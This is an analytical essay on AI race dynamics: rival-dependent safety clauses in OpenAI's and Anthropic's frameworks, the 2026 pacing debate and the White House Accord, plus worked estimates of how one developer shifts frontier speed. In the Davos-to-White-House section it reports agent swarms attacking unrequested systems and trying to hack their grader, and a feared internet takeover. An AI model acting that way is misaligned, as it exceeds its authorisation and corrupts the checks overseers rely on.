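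2. High safety standards slow a developer down.
3. Reckless developers are more likely to cause a catastrophe than cautious ones.
4. Without regulation, cautious developers adopt more of the costly measures that safety researchers recommend.

If these premises hold, cautious developers lose ground each time researchers show that another costly safeguard is necessary, because they adopt it. Under weak regulation, good safety research could therefore produce a more reckless leader than poor safety research would.

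The size of the effect depends on the second premise. Suppose two labs start level and, as in Gan's model, each uses half its computing power for capability research. One then moves some of that share to safety. The table relates chips to research speed by the same rule as before and assumes that neither lab's stock of chips grows. The last column shows how many more chips in total the cautious lab would need to match its rival's speed.

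| Share of all computing power moved to safety | Cautious lab's speed | Months behind after 18 months | Extra chips needed to keep up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 95% | 1 | 11% |
| 10 points | 89% | 2 | 25% |
| 20 points | 77% | 4 | 67% |

The smallest of these shifts would be hard to notice among companies that overtake each other every few weeks. The largest would put a joint leader about as far behind as Kimi K3 was in July 2026. If the first premise is right, the gap would then keep widening faster than the table suggests.

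The second premise fails when safety work makes a product better. In a 2023 document, Anthropic defends reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings teach a model to give better answers, as real safety research that also has commercial value. Its co-founder Jack Clark told Perrigo that the company's "essential bet" is to show that safer technology makes more money. If safer models earn enough to pay for the extra chips in the table, the cautious lab keeps up. The fourth premise also fails, because reckless developers will copy a technique that sells.

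But a safety technique that spreads because it makes models easier to sell also brings money into the race. Critics of Anthropic's founders make this complaint about training on human feedback, which helped turn GPT models into popular products. So safety work that pays for itself is unlikely to put a reckless developer in the lead, but it may speed up everyone. Delays and refusals, by contrast, slow the developer that adopts them and give its rivals little commercial reason to follow.

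Anthropic's history contradicts the simplest version of the argument. It was known as the most cautious of the leading companies, yet it caught up with OpenAI in about three years and was ahead in revenue by May 2026. Its safety measures may have been only a small burden, or they may have attracted enough staff and customers to make up for it. Critics would add that Anthropic stayed competitive because it was less cautious than its reputation suggested. It is also only one company, and its strategy would get far less attention if it had failed.

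Anthropic's refusal to accept the Pentagon's terms shows how hard it is to predict the effect of caution on a developer's business. As the argument implies, Anthropic lost a contract to a more willing competitor, but at the height of the dispute it was gaining a million users a day. It couldn't count on gaining users from a safeguard the public never hears about, such as an extra month of testing. A law requiring the same month of testing would remove the disadvantage, but only among the developers it covered.

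## Promises to slow down that depend on rivals

A developer can also limit the disadvantage of being cautious by making its promises depend on what its rivals do. OpenAI added such a clause to its safety framework in April 2025, and Anthropic rewrote its own framework along similar lines in February 2026. Under these clauses, a developer well behind the leaders could in some circumstances release the leaders from a promise to wait.

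### OpenAI's exception for careless rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of dangerous ability, and sets two thresholds for each: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches *High* if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI may not release a High model without adequate safeguards. A model reaches *Critical* if it creates a new kind of threat, and OpenAI must then have safeguards even during development. OpenAI had not yet worked out those safeguards, so it promised to halt further development of Critical models until it had.

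The exception concerns *marginal risk*, the danger that a model adds to what other models already pose. It applies if another frontier developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm this, it may lower its own requirements for that kind of ability, but only if:

- it judges that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
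- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- it stays more protective than the other developer and shares information to support that claim.

A group of senior staff makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. OpenAI doesn't need an outsider to agree that the rival has been careless.

The thresholds are fixed levels of ability, so a follower can trigger the exception with a model that is dangerous but less capable than OpenAI's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the new framework objected to this exception in particular. OpenAI also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose when it makes the more routine decision of whether its safeguards are sufficient for a release. A careless follower could therefore make weaker safeguards look sufficient without OpenAI having to invoke the exception and announce it publicly.

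### Anthropic's change of February 2026

Anthropic originally promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, as the research organisation GovAI explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. That promise didn't depend on what other developers did, but Anthropic replaced it in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would determine how fast AI advanced, and the more careful ones could no longer do useful research on safety. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

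The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals' actions from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it can't commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally, but it makes three commitments that depend on what competitors do. Two of them concern *highly capable* models, which could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams. In February, Anthropic's test, which it has since revised, was whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. METR's estimate that Anthropic's rate of progress has roughly doubled suggests the company is at or near that threshold, although METR measured from a later baseline.

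The table sets the three commitments beside OpenAI's exception.

| Clause | Trigger | What the company may or must do | Effect a follower can have |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's exception | A rival has a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | May lower its own safeguards | Triggers it with a careless release |
| Anthropic in the lead | Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clearly no rival soon will | Must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Ends the duty by getting close |
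| Careful competitors | Every rival that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong safety argument | Must match their safety, delaying if necessary | Ends the duty by being careless, if it is close enough to count |
| A better safeguard | A rival has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Must make a significant effort to match it, but need not delay | Triggers it with good safety work |

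The chief executive and the staff member responsible for the policy normally decide whether Anthropic goes ahead. If their case relies heavily on the danger that other developers' models already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve it. Anthropic must also publish how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors'. It is therefore harder to argue at Anthropic that rivals "would do it anyway" than at OpenAI, where the board committee only oversees the decision.

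Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". In April, Anthropic added that it might also pause in cases that the three commitments don't cover. The July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* says the company "would strongly consider" doing so, which leaves it free not to.

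### What a follower's risky release would allow

Suppose a follower six months behind releases an open-weight model that is very good at hacking and has no safeguards. If OpenAI is the leader, its decision goes as follows:

1. **Check the threshold.** The follower's model is about as good as OpenAI's best model of six months ago. If OpenAI reached High nine months ago, the follower has now reached it too. If OpenAI got there only three months ago, the follower's model falls short and the exception doesn't apply.
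2. **Compare safeguards.** This is easy, because anyone can download the model and confirm that it has none.
3. **Judge the added risk.** Relaxing the safeguards on an OpenAI model of similar ability would add little, since hackers can already use the follower's. Relaxing them on OpenAI's newest model would give hackers something six months better, so OpenAI should conclude that it can't.
4. **Announce the change and stay stricter than the rival.** Almost any safeguard is stricter than none.

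The exception would therefore help OpenAI mostly with older models and would do little to advance the frontier. Only the Critical threshold can stop development, and a follower six months behind would normally reach it six months after OpenAI. That follower could cut a pause short only if the pause would otherwise last about six months, and OpenAI's partial pause over Astra in August lasted two weeks.

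Suppose Anthropic is the leader. It has the first highly capable model and can't yet make a strong argument that the risk is contained, and the follower is its closest rival. Its policy doesn't define "soon" or a "significant lead". If "soon" means within three months, Anthropic must hold back at first, but after three months the follower is close enough to end that duty. If "soon" means within six months, the duty never begins.

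A follower fast enough to stay close ends Anthropic's duty as leader, whether or not it is careful. Anthropic must then match a careful follower's safety, delaying if necessary, but it has neither duty if the follower is careless. Even then, Anthropic still isn't free to drop its existing protections, such as those against chemical and biological weapons, because it has said it will maintain or improve them whatever others do.

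Another leading developer would usually release Anthropic from its duty long before a follower could. OpenAI's best model was roughly level with Anthropic's in November 2026, so Anthropic could hardly have had clear evidence that no competitor would soon match it. A follower matters to this clause only when one company is well ahead of everyone else.

### From Davos to the White House

Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, spoke at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. When Anthropic changed its policy the following month, Semafor reported that the two had recently suggested no AI company could slow development alone without input from regulators.

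By September, Amodei wanted to start slowing down anyway. He gave two reasons in his first essay on pacing, published on 12 September. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The agents also tried to hack the program that was grading them. Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He thought that slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but that an extra year or two could now greatly reduce them.

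He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives independent evaluators ongoing access similar to that of its own staff.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

The evaluators are all that Anthropic committed to. They don't slow anything down, but they could let rivals check whether a later promise to slow down is being kept. That ability to check seems essential, based on the game theory of pacing.

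Altman agreed with Amodei and said OpenAI would also let in evaluators, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. He added that pacing did not mean stopping and that progress would stay rapid. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* gives Elon Musk's full reply as "Dario is right." Musk later said that research itself was unlikely to slow but that companies could hold back new capabilities from the public. Holding them back would lengthen the deployment lag but leave the frontier moving as fast as before. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Hassabis also expressed support. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called for "deliberate pacing" but argued that a handful of companies should not control AI.

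Meta's reply shows how a follower can support restraint without slowing down yet. Alexandr Wang said Meta was rapidly increasing the share of its effort that goes into alignment, which means making AI systems do what people intend. The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action* quotes him as saying that alignment could limit scaling "as we get closer to the frontier". Meta's best model in August was about six months behind the frontier, so any such limit lay in the future.

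President Trump rejected a significant slowdown on 13 September, saying "Whoever wins AI wins." Asianet Newsable reports that he accepted that some guardrails might be necessary but feared that too many restrictions would let China overtake the United States.

On 29 September, Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of protection. Each company should have:

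- internal controls on its models during training and deployment;
- a team that checks the controls;
- an outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent board committee that oversees all of this.

Unlike the clauses in the companies' own frameworks, the Accord's commitments don't depend on rivals. They apply equally to the leaders and to followers such as Meta and xAI. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the signatories promised to carry them out whether or not a law required it. But NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* points out that the Accord has no penalties and doesn't specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply.

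The Accord also sets no limit on the speed of development. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Seventeen days after Amodei's essay, the industry and the government agreed on something close to the evaluators he proposed, but not on the slowdown.

### Objections to pacing

David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, objected the day after the essay appeared that the leading developers could slow down by themselves. In a post quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he told Anthropic and OpenAI, "You guys are the frontier." He said that if their unreleased models frightened them, they should slow down without asking for new regulations, antitrust relief, or evaluators to police competitors who were not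 even at the frontier. He added that slowing down was in their own interest because they could be liable for a damaging cyberattack and customers prefer predictable models.

Sacks is right that companies well behind the frontier can't advance it, so if the two leaders both slowed down, the frontier would slow at least until another company caught up. But neither leader can slow it while the other keeps going. Sacks proposes that they "agree not to build" superintelligence, though antitrust law may forbid competitors from agreeing to hold back a product. Amodei said that some useful forms of coordination would need government support for legal reasons. Sacks dismissed that request as an attempt to form a cartel.

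His description of the frontier as a duopoly was also soon out of date. Google took first place on the Artificial Analysis index about six weeks later, so an agreement between Anthropic and OpenAI would probably have had to include Google.

Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that lawsuits are necessary but not enough, because a company's incentives don't match the harm it could do. A company can't pay for more damage than it is worth, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent the largest disasters.

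**Slowing down protects the incumbents.** The investor Michael Burry called the proposals self-serving. He said competition was "coming up fast" and talk of danger was useful hype for companies about to sell shares. Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race at the time. He accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but doubts that the industry should regulate itself.

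Whether a slowdown helps incumbents depends on who has to slow down. In the earlier example, a follower that started five points behind was 19 points behind a year later, because only the leader had doubled its speed. If only the leader slowed to the follower's speed, the gap would stay at five points. A limit that applies only to models beyond the current frontier therefore helps followers keep up.

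Burry's objection is stronger against rules that followers must also obey. Amodei's proposed law would cover companies at or near the frontier, and the cost of audits and evaluators would be harder for the smaller ones to bear. Anthropic recommends in its policy that smaller developers be spared unnecessary burdens, but a law might not spare them. A slower frontier would also let the leaders sell each model for longer before a better one replaced it. So Burry may be right that the leaders would profit, even if their followers would too.

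One objection to slowing down is that China would catch up. Sacks thought China very unlikely to join a global agreement, and the first Chinese reactions support him. The Global Times, a state newspaper, described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI development. The Bulgarian newspaper *24 Chasa* reports that Amodei listed several possible levels of international cooperation, from banning clearly dangerous uses to a general slowdown or pause. He considered a general slowdown unlikely in the near future because it would be hard to verify and countries might cheat.

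Amodei answers that the United States can slow down a little and still stay ahead, especially if it keeps restricting exports of advanced chips to China. The size of the lead partly supports this. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, so a six-week delay would use up about a fifth of the lead, or about a third if the lead were only four months. Followers that rely on copying would also slow down, as in Gan's catch-up formula. But several such delays in a row could use up the whole lead, so Amodei's answer works only for brief or occasional delays.

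### What the companies had done by December

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, cites an earlier pledge by Anthropic to slow down only if every rival did the same. The blogger had called this a pledge that Anthropic would never have to keep. In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei announced measures that don't depend on what rivals do. The table compares them with the other commitments and proposals. The estimates for the waiting periods assume that waiting slows only the research that would have used the new model.

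| Commitment or proposal | Who has to act | Direct effect on the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluators inside the company | Each company alone | None |
| The Accord's controls and audits | Each signatory alone | None, unless a problem stops a project |
| Later start to training Anthropic's next model | Anthropic alone | At least six weeks, once |
| 14-day wait before using a new model to improve later ones | Anthropic alone | Days per model |
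| Halt to Critical models without safeguards | OpenAI alone, unless its exception applies | As long as the safeguards take |
| Delay to highly capable models | Anthropic, if its rivals are far behind or careful | As long as the safeguards take |
| 60–90-day wait before using a new model to improve later ones | Every leading company, under a new law | Weeks per model |
| Agreed limits on the speed of progress | All the leading companies, with government support | Possibly large |

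Anthropic postponed the start of its next model's *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, from November to January 2027. It wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no security incident prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the American leaders are rarely more than a few months apart.

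The company also gave up some of its research effort. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and similar work, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others. These staff make up at least 2 percent of its roughly 5,300 employees, and probably a much larger share of its researchers. Small-scale research and development continued during the delay.

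Outsiders can't confirm how much the delay slowed Anthropic because they never saw the original schedule. The best evidence that the delay happened is Anthropic's share prospectus of 26 October, in which the company told investors it had recently delayed pretraining by more than a month. Tech Trenches, though scornful of the announcement, accepts that there was some delay, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic also warned in the prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors.

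Even a real six-week delay would be hard to see in public test scores. In six weeks, the frontier rises about 1.6 points on Epoch AI's index at the old rate, or 3.2 points at twice that rate, and each model's score is uncertain by about three points either way. Any effect would also appear only when Anthropic released the delayed model, well into 2027.

The public evidence up to December shows no slowdown. METR's estimate and Claude Fable 5.2's score in November suggest progress at least as fast as before. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay, although it must have done most of the work on that model beforehand. Financial analysts Dan Ives and Gene Munster also played down the effect of the September debate, Ives on spending and Munster on model development.

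**The waiting period would cost less time than its length suggests.** For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making later models more capable. It will still use it for safety and security research, and it can continue its other research with older models. If the new model would have made research k times as fast, the time lost is:

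time lost = length of the wait × (1 − 1/k)

| Research speed with the new model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times as fast | 2 days | 10 days | 15 days |
| Twice as fast | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 10 times as fast | 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

The wait delays research most when a new model would greatly speed it up, which is when self-improvement is most dangerous. The wait also gives researchers time to study the model first. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Amodei said the wait could get longer over time. But Anthropic decides for itself which research counts as safety work, and a project to make a model more reliable could easily count as both safety and capability research.

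In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers a 14-day wait for each generation of Claude hopelessly inadequate. He calculates that six more generations would gain the world only 84 days, even if all progress stopped during each wait. He wants Anthropic to stop unilaterally, and objects that it won't adopt even the 60–90-day wait unless its competitors do the same.

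If a new model would double the speed of research, a 90-day wait would set Anthropic back about 45 days, roughly as long as the six-week delay to pretraining that it has already accepted on its own. But Anthropic would lose another 45 days with each new frontier model. If OpenAI didn't also wait, Anthropic would be about three months behind after two models and would no longer set the pace.

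## Estimating one developer's effect: a worked example

The effect of a leader working 3 percent harder is hard to compare with the effect of it losing 8 percent of its chips until both are in the same unit. One solution is to express each effect as a percentage change in the frontier's speed, add the percentages, and convert the total into months.

This example uses an invented developer whose best model is six months behind the leaders' best models. Without this developer, the leaders would reach some milestone in 24 months. All the inputs below are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for a real company. The exercise can still show which inputs matter most and what would have to be true for each to be right.

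### Adding up the effects

The estimate has four inputs:

- **The leaders' reaction:** how much faster they do research because the follower worries them.
- **Ideas:** how much the follower's published work speeds them up.
- **Funding:** how much they gain from money that the follower's presence draws into the field.
- **Chips and staff:** how much they lose because the follower buys chips and hires people they would have used.

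If the inputs sum to s, the leaders move at 1 + s times their original speed, and the milestone comes forward by:

months gained = 24 − 24 / (1 + s)

| Case | Leaders' reaction | Ideas | Funding | Chips and staff | Total | Milestone arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | +3% | +2% | +2% | −4% | +3% | 0.7 months earlier |
| High | +5% | +4% | +4% | −2% | +11% | 2.4 months earlier |
| Low | +1% | +1% | 0 | −6% | −4% | 1 month later |

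In the high case, a follower alarms the leaders, publishes good research and uses few chips the leaders wanted. In the low case, a rich company with weak research outbids the leaders for chips and offers them little in return.

The middle case brings the milestone forward by three weeks, which is less than the uncertainty created by the inputs. If each input could be off by two percentage points in either direction, and the errors were independent, the total would typically fall between −1 and +7 percent, or between a week's delay and a gain of about a month and a half.

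The formula also assumes that the leaders would otherwise move at a constant speed. In Gan's model, research capacity doubles every year as chips accumulate. A lab that hurries reaches the later stages before its newest chips arrive, so it gains less time than the simple formula predicts. For a milestone 24 months away, his equations give:

months to the milestone = 12 × log₂(1 + 3 / (1 + s))

The gain shrinks from 0.7 to 0.4 months in the middle case and from 2.4 to 1.3 months in the high case. The delay in the low case shrinks from a month to about two weeks.

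The simple formula would be exact if research sped up only because AI got better at helping with it, with no growth in chips or staff. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that for AI progress to keep accelerating in that way, each extra point on Epoch AI's capability index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent. Anthropic engineers reported a fourfold gain in productivity over the 16 points of progress since early 2025, which comes to 9 percent a point, and the fourfold figure is probably too high. Growth in chips and staff therefore still seems to matter a lot, and the smaller estimates of the developer's effect are probably closer to the truth.

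### How much chips and researchers add

This estimate depends on how much faster a lab would move with more computing power or more researchers. Research on whether AI will speed up its own development depends on the same quantities, and economists and forecasters have tried several ways of measuring them.

Cunningham and colleagues divide the growth of algorithmic efficiency by the growth of research effort. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model of a given quality. In the estimates they collected, it grew about threefold a year for pretraining alone and between 3.5-fold and tenfold across the whole training process. Staff at the leading labs grew two- to threefold a year, and the total stock of AI chips grew 3.3-fold. They use about threefold for both efficiency and effort, which gives a ratio of 1, so in the long run 1 percent more research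 effort makes algorithms about 1 percent more efficient. But staff and chips grew together, so this method can't separate their effects.

**Spending shares.** A company that spends its research budget well should get the same progress from its last dollar on chips as from its last dollar on staff. Each input's share of spending then measures how much research effort responds to changes in that input. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If that also holds for research as a whole, a lab that lost 10 percent of its researchers would lose about 3 percent of its research effort.

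*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, a period when computing became much cheaper relative to salaries. If computing can easily replace researchers, companies should have bought much more of it per employee. In the paper's basic model, a 1 percent change in relative prices changed the ratio of computing to staff by 2.6 percent, which means that each can replace the other fairly easily. In a second model, which accounts for bigger AI models needing bigger experiments, the figure was indistinguishable from zero, which means that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra computing power.

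Twenty-seven observations are too few to show which model is right. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company's research computing was a third of its training computing in every year. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI's split was very different in 2024, with 90 percent of its research and development computing going to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would do no harm if the true ratio were constant, but Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the second result could be badly wrong if it changed over the years.

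**Informed judgement.** Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post by an AI safety organisation, proposes this formula for progress in algorithms:

speed of progress = (speed of staff)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45

The post describes exponents from 0.3 to 0.7 as somewhat plausible. The first term measures how fast people work, and according to the post, hiring more people helps much less than making the existing ones faster.

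The table applies these estimates to a leader that loses a tenth of its research chips or a tenth of its researchers.

| Basis | 10% fewer research chips | 10% fewer researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Gan's assumption | 5% slower | Not modelled |
| Redwood Research's judgement | 5% slower (3–7%) | At most 6% slower (3–7%) |
| Spending shares | 7% slower | 3% slower |
| Whitfill and Wu's second model, if chips are the scarcer input | Up to 10% slower | No effect |

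The estimates for chips agree to within a factor of about three. The figures for researchers are much less certain, and experts also disagree about how much faster staff would have to work to double the overall pace of AI progress. Redwood Research's formula gives 5.3 times, and Redwood says the AI Futures Project's model gives about eight. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), only some of that model's parameters come from data, and the rest are intuitive guesses. Anthropic's published figures imply about 40 times, if the company means the same thing by productivity, which Redwood doubts.

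METR's investigation of Anthropic provides a rough check. Staff reported a twelvefold productivity gain with the company's best internal model. By Redwood Research's formula, that gain should make overall progress almost three times as fast, but METR measured a factor of 1.9. Staff may have overestimated their gains, or faster staff may matter less than the formula implies. The measurement also covers a whole year, and that model didn't exist for most of it.

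All but the first row of the table concern research on algorithms, but progress also comes from training models with more computing power. Redwood Research attributes about two-thirds of progress to algorithms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives growth rates of about fivefold a year for training compute and two- to sixfold for algorithmic efficiency, which imply that algorithms contribute between 30 and 53 percent. Redwood Research's share looks high by comparison. It would fit if training compute now grew more slowly, for example at the 2.6-fold a year that Epoch AI's *AI scaling* gives for computing capacity, and algorithmic efficiency grew almost sevenfold.

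Companies could narrow these ranges cheaply. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both. A randomised experiment would be more reliable but cost far more.

### What the middle case would require

We can use these estimates to translate each input into something an outsider could look for. The table uses Gan's assumption that research speed rises with the square root of computing power.

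| Input | Middle case | What would have to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders' reaction | +3% | Leaders put 6% more computing power into research |
| Ideas | +2% | By the end, the follower's ideas let leaders train an equally good model with about 10% less computing power |
| Funding | +2% | Leaders get 4% more research chips |
| Chips and staff | −4% | Leaders have 8% fewer research chips |

**Leaders' reaction.** The 3 percent figure used here matches the earlier success-rate example for a leader that already faces one strong rival. That example gave under 2 percent for a leader facing two strong rivals, as in late 2026. Using 2 percent here would cut the middle case from 0.7 months to 0.5.

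**Ideas.** A 2 percent gain in speed saves about two weeks over the two years. If training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, two weeks of progress is worth about 10 percent of the computing power needed to train a model. Small savings can be cheap to find. METR (2026) studied the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and estimated that each further 1 percent improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. Leaders could easily pay for such improvements themselves, and many of the improvements may not work on large models. The 2 percent figure is therefore justified only if the follower publishes something that works at the frontier and that the leaders wouldn't soon have found.

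**Chips and staff.** In the earlier example, the leaders spent $80 billion a year on chips. If supply was fixed, a follower that spent about $7 billion would reduce the leaders' chips by 8 percent. If supply rose by 1 percent for each 1 percent rise in price, the follower would have to spend about $14 billion to have the same effect. Under Redwood Research's formula, the leaders would have to lose 13 percent of their research chips to slow down by 4 percent, because the formula assumes that training compute keeps growing as before.

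At Epoch AI's growth rate of 2.6-fold a year, a leader that loses 8 percent of its chips falls about a month behind where it would have been, and it stays a month behind as long as growth continues at that rate. A follower that slowed the growth itself would do more damage. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) combined OpenAI's past spending on computing with the company's own forecasts, in which growth slows by 2030. Under that slowdown, AI that can complete month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033, rather than in 2029 if the earlier trend continued. A single follower is unlikely to restrict the leaders' chips that much.

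### Changing the distance and the safety stance

The next table repeats the middle case with different developers. It has one more column, because a close follower can itself advance the frontier and a developer's safety stance can change how much safety work the leaders do.

| Developer | Leaders' reaction | Ideas | Funding | Chips and staff | Other effects | Total | Milestone arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
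| Six months behind | +3% | +2% | +2% | −4% | 0 | +3% | 0.7 months earlier |
| One month behind | +6% | +3% | +3% | −7% | +3% | +8% | 1.8 months earlier |
| 18 months behind | 0 | +1% | 0 | −1% | 0 | 0 | On the same date |
| Six months behind, cautious | +2% | +1% | +2% | −4% | −1% | 0 | On the same date |
| Six months behind, incautious | +4% | +3% | +2% | −4% | +1% | +6% | 1.4 months earlier |

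A developer **one month behind** could overtake the leaders, so they react more strongly. In the success-rate example, a leader facing two strong rivals works about 6 percent harder when a third joins. The developer is also more likely to have ideas the leaders lack, and investors are more likely to back it. The extra 3 percent accounts for the times when the developer reaches a new level of capability first.

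It also needs many more chips. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) calculates that a lab starting a year late can match a full-speed lab's path with an eighth of its own computing power instead of half, because its stock of chips has quadrupled in the meantime. By the same reasoning, a developer that repeats the leader's progress six months later needs half as many research chips as the leader then has. A developer one month behind needs 89 percent as many, and one 18 months behind needs an eighth. The table scales the loss of chips and staff in these proportions.

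The leaders have little reason to fear a developer eighteen months behind them, and customers who need the best models won't switch to it. It can still publish a useful idea, as a university can. But a developer may be far behind because it uses its chips badly rather than because it has few of them. If it has as many chips as the leaders, it belongs in the low case, however far behind it is.

**Cautious.** If the leaders believe this developer will delay a risky model, they have less reason to hurry. The developer also publishes less capability research, as Anthropic said it did in 2023. It takes just as many chips from the leaders, even if it uses more of them for safety. The last 1 percent comes from the example it sets. In Gan's model, a leader slows down by about 1 percent if it moves one percentage point of its computing power from capability research to safety.

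An **incautious** developer might skip tests to catch up, so the leaders leave themselves less time. It also publishes its methods and model weights freely. The leaders respond to its lower standards by moving a percentage point of their computing power from safety to capability research. In Gan's model, where safety gets only 5 percent of computing power, this cuts safety's share by a fifth and increases speed by 1 percent. The harm to safety could easily matter more than the extra speed.

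### Errors that distort the estimate

It is easy to count the leaders' reaction again as funding. Suppose a leader responds to a follower by raising money and buying more chips for research. Entering 3 percent for the reaction and another 2 percent for the new money counts the same chips twice. Without the second entry, the middle case falls from +3 to +1 percent, and the gain from three weeks to one. Funding should include only money that would have reached the leaders even if they had ignored the follower.

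Treating releases as progress can produce a much larger error. In the earlier example, a leader released its next model after five months instead of six, an apparent 20 percent rise in its release rate. Entering 20 percent in the formula would bring the milestone forward by four months, although the leader's research may not have sped up at all. Counting only public releases can also miss progress. Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone could fit a single jump with no lasting change in speed, and that including newer unreleased models raised the estimate of Anthropic's speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

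The estimate is also misleading if it ignores who would have taken the developer's place. The cautious developer in the table has no effect compared with an industry with one fewer company. But if an incautious developer of equal strength would otherwise have won the same customers and investors, the cautious one delays the milestone by 1.4 months. If a nearly identical company would have appeared, the effect is close to zero in every row. Likewise, if the developer's chips and staff would otherwise have gone to another follower, the leaders lost nothing and the −4 percent should be left out.

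Relying on one episode tends to exaggerate the effect, since the best-known episodes are a biased sample. Rumours of Claude may have brought ChatGPT forward by up to three and a half months. Taking that much off a 24-month timetable would require a 17 percent increase in speed, well above the high case. But ChatGPT was a product launch, prompted by a rival with a model of similar quality. A better match for a company six months behind is August 2026, when OpenAI paused work on its next flagship despite launches by five followers.
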